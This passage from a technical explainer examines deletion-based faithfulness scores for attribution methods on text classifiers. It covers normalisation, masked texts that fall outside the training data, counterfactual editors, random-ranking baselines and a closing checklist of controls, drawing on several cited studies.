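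A beam of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the limits didn't settle until the beam reached 1,000, although its texts are shorter than many of the others. Edin and colleagues suspect that interactions are the cause but haven't tested this. The OR model shows how interactions could have this effect. All four first deletions have no effect, so a beam of 1 picks one arbitrarily. If it starts with x₃, it then deletes x₄ for an immediate gain of 0.3 and ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues advise doubling the beam until the limits stop changing. A normalised score above 1 also indicates that the beam was too small.

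On real models, the limits varied widely. For short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues then compared rankings before and after normalising, with twelve models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is reversed:

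| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly changed the ranking of models but not of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The ranking of methods is stable partly because normalising shifts and stretches every method's score on a given text equally, so their order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts. The figures for SNLI and AG-News are rough because only three of the models were trained on each, and with three models one swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

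Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare unnormalised scores across models, and think their conclusions may need re-examining. But normalising doesn't remove the effect of interactions. The Shapley ranking gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 for the OR model and 0.73 for the AND model. A random order averages 0.5 for the linear models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalised score of 0.6 would therefore be better than chance for the OR model but worse than chance for the AND model.

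This also makes it harder to interpret differences that remain after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model may violate assumptions behind the methods, such as independence between words. It is also possible that a ranking of single words can't score well for that model, however accurate the ranking is.

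### Texts unlike the training data

Normalising also leaves the shortened texts as strange as before. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (*Robust Infidelity*, 2023) masked words in an excerpt from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", in the order given by integrated gradients. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%. Masking two more words, which left only "words", raised it to 95%. The end of such a curve mostly shows how a model responds to a row of placeholder tokens.

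Models differ in how they respond to deleted words even if they are equally accurate. Crothers and colleagues masked words until the prediction changed, and counted a model's explanations as more faithful if fewer words had to be masked. On Wikipedia comments, a BERT and a RoBERTa model had similar F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7), but their faithfulness scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

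About 91% of the comments in this dataset are non-toxic, and deleting words from a non-toxic comment rarely makes it toxic. If the tested sample had the same mix, BERT must have classified most of the non-toxic comments as toxic at some point during masking. Its higher score therefore reflects worse behaviour on masked texts, not better explanations.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and that masking words can break this expectation. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains it by masking. Every masked input is the same lone mask token, which never appeared in training. The output for that token depends on the random starting weights and training settings, and so do all explanations and scores that use it. Hase and colleagues don't accept the usual objection, that the output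 might fall only because the text looks strange, because for a single trained model, replacing the words did cause the fall.

Madsen and colleagues turn this into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. *Agreement* means the attribution scores predict the effects of a stated family of edits to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means the model was trained on edits of that kind. Deleting words from an ordinary classifier's input fails the validity condition, whatever the scores are. Agreement depends on which edits the family includes. An occlusion score is by definition the effect of deleting one word, so it is exact for that edit, but occlusion scores can be completely wrong about the effect of deleting two words together.

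### Training on masked texts

Training with masks, the remedy that Madsen and colleagues use, meets the validity condition. Hase and colleagues had tested it on ordinary classifiers. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This made the models much more robust to missing words and lowered their accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points on six datasets.

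However, this training produces a different model, so the method suits someone about to train a classifier but not someone auditing one already in use. The training might also make the model rely less on the interaction shortcut one wants to study. If each copy keeps a random 10% of the tokens, a given word survives in 10% of the copies, but both words of a given pair survive in only about 1%, so the model is trained on single words far more often than on pairs.

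### Replacing words with natural ones

Another approach leaves the model alone and replaces words with others that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model as an editor. The test then works as follows:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label.
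3. If the prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The attribution method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explained predictions from two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and the other a general-purpose model that follows instructions. They called a text unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For the general-purpose version on SST-2, texts were unusual 93% to 99% of the time when words were replaced with a mask token, 20% to 81% when words were erased, and 1% to 11% when the editors were used.

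The table shows the average share of tokens masked with one of the editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, AG-News | General-purpose, SST-2 | General-purpose, AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
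| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Only two of the methods in the table clearly beat a random order, and only with the fine-tuned model on SST-2. Using a baseline of zeros and just five steps may have lowered the scores for integrated gradients.

The test also mixes the effect of removing a word with the effect of adding one. If the editor replaces "the" with "terrible", the prediction may change even though the model did not use "the". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor might exploit the model's shortcuts to change the label. When a prediction depends on a combination in which every word is necessary, changing one word can be enough to change the prediction, so a method that finds only that word gets a perfect score.

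### Comparing with random words

The toy models show that a score means little without knowing what a random ranking would get. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into the test. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alter the rest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

share retained = (output with only the top tokens − output for an empty text) / (output for the full text − output for an empty text)

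They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level. They also alter the other tokens in two ways, deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out tokens that point to a label.

Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the top words. The probability of "positive" is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one, a difference of 0.28. If the probability is 0.72 after deleting the other words, the share of that difference retained is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. If it is 0.61 after replacing the other words instead, the share is 0.39 and the win rate is 68%.

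Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients as explanations for seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. When they scored the explanations by deleting words, 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and dataset had a win rate below 50%, the level expected by chance. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, including the lowest, 29.5%, for GPT-2 on an NLI dataset. They call these 18 explanations "anti-faithful", which is too strong for many of them, because half were within five points of chance.

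The method of altering the text could matter as much as the explanation. For attention weights in Llama 3.2 on the same NLI dataset, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On IMDB, the same model had a lower win rate with deletion (71.3%) than with replacement (91.8%). In 5 of the 28 combinations with attention, switching the method moved the result across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They treat agreement between the two methods as strong evidence and a gap as a measure of uncertainty. This rule is sensible, but they tested it on very few cases with a known outcome.

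An explanation can have a high raw score and still do worse than a random selection. Basu and Chakraborty also tested sentences of written reasoning instead of words. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%. Removing almost any sentences damaged the output, and removing random ones usually damaged it more.

### Checklist

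Before comparing two scores, check what differs between them:

| What differs | Can the scores be compared? |
|---|---|
| Only the attribution method | yes, on the same texts and with the same way of deleting |
| The model, even if only the random seed | only after normalising, and with caution if words interact |
| The dataset or the length of the texts | as for models |
| The way of deleting or replacing words | no, report the results separately |
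| The criterion, such as comprehensiveness or infidelity | no, they test different claims |

The following controls catch most of the problems above:

1. Report comprehensiveness and sufficiency together.
2. Score at least 50 random rankings of the same texts.
3. Repeat the test with a second way of removing words, preferably one that produces natural text.
4. Record the model's output for an empty text, to see which label it falls back on.
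5. If the scores are normalised, enlarge the beam until the limits stop changing.
6. Try the attribution method on a similar model with a planted pair of words.

Even with all these controls, a good score doesn't show that the attribution found a whole combination. Suppose a text has 20 words, and the output depends on only two of them. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the rule no longer holds. One ranking puts both words at the top, and another puts one at the top and the other at the bottom:

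| Rule | Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both at the top | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AND | one at the top, one at the bottom | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OR | both at the top | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| OR | one at the top, one at the bottom | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| XOR, as in "never fails" | both at the top | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| XOR, as in "never fails" | one at the top, one at the bottom | 0.95 | 0.95 |

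Under AND, comprehensiveness is perfect even if the ranking misses one of the words, and only sufficiency reveals the mistake. Under OR, sufficiency is perfect despite the missing word, and only comprehensiveness reveals the mistake. When both words are at the top of the ranking, AND and OR get nearly the same scores, so the scores don't show which rule the model uses. Under XOR, deleting both words restores the original output, so comprehensiveness is far higher for a ranking that misses a word than for one that finds both.
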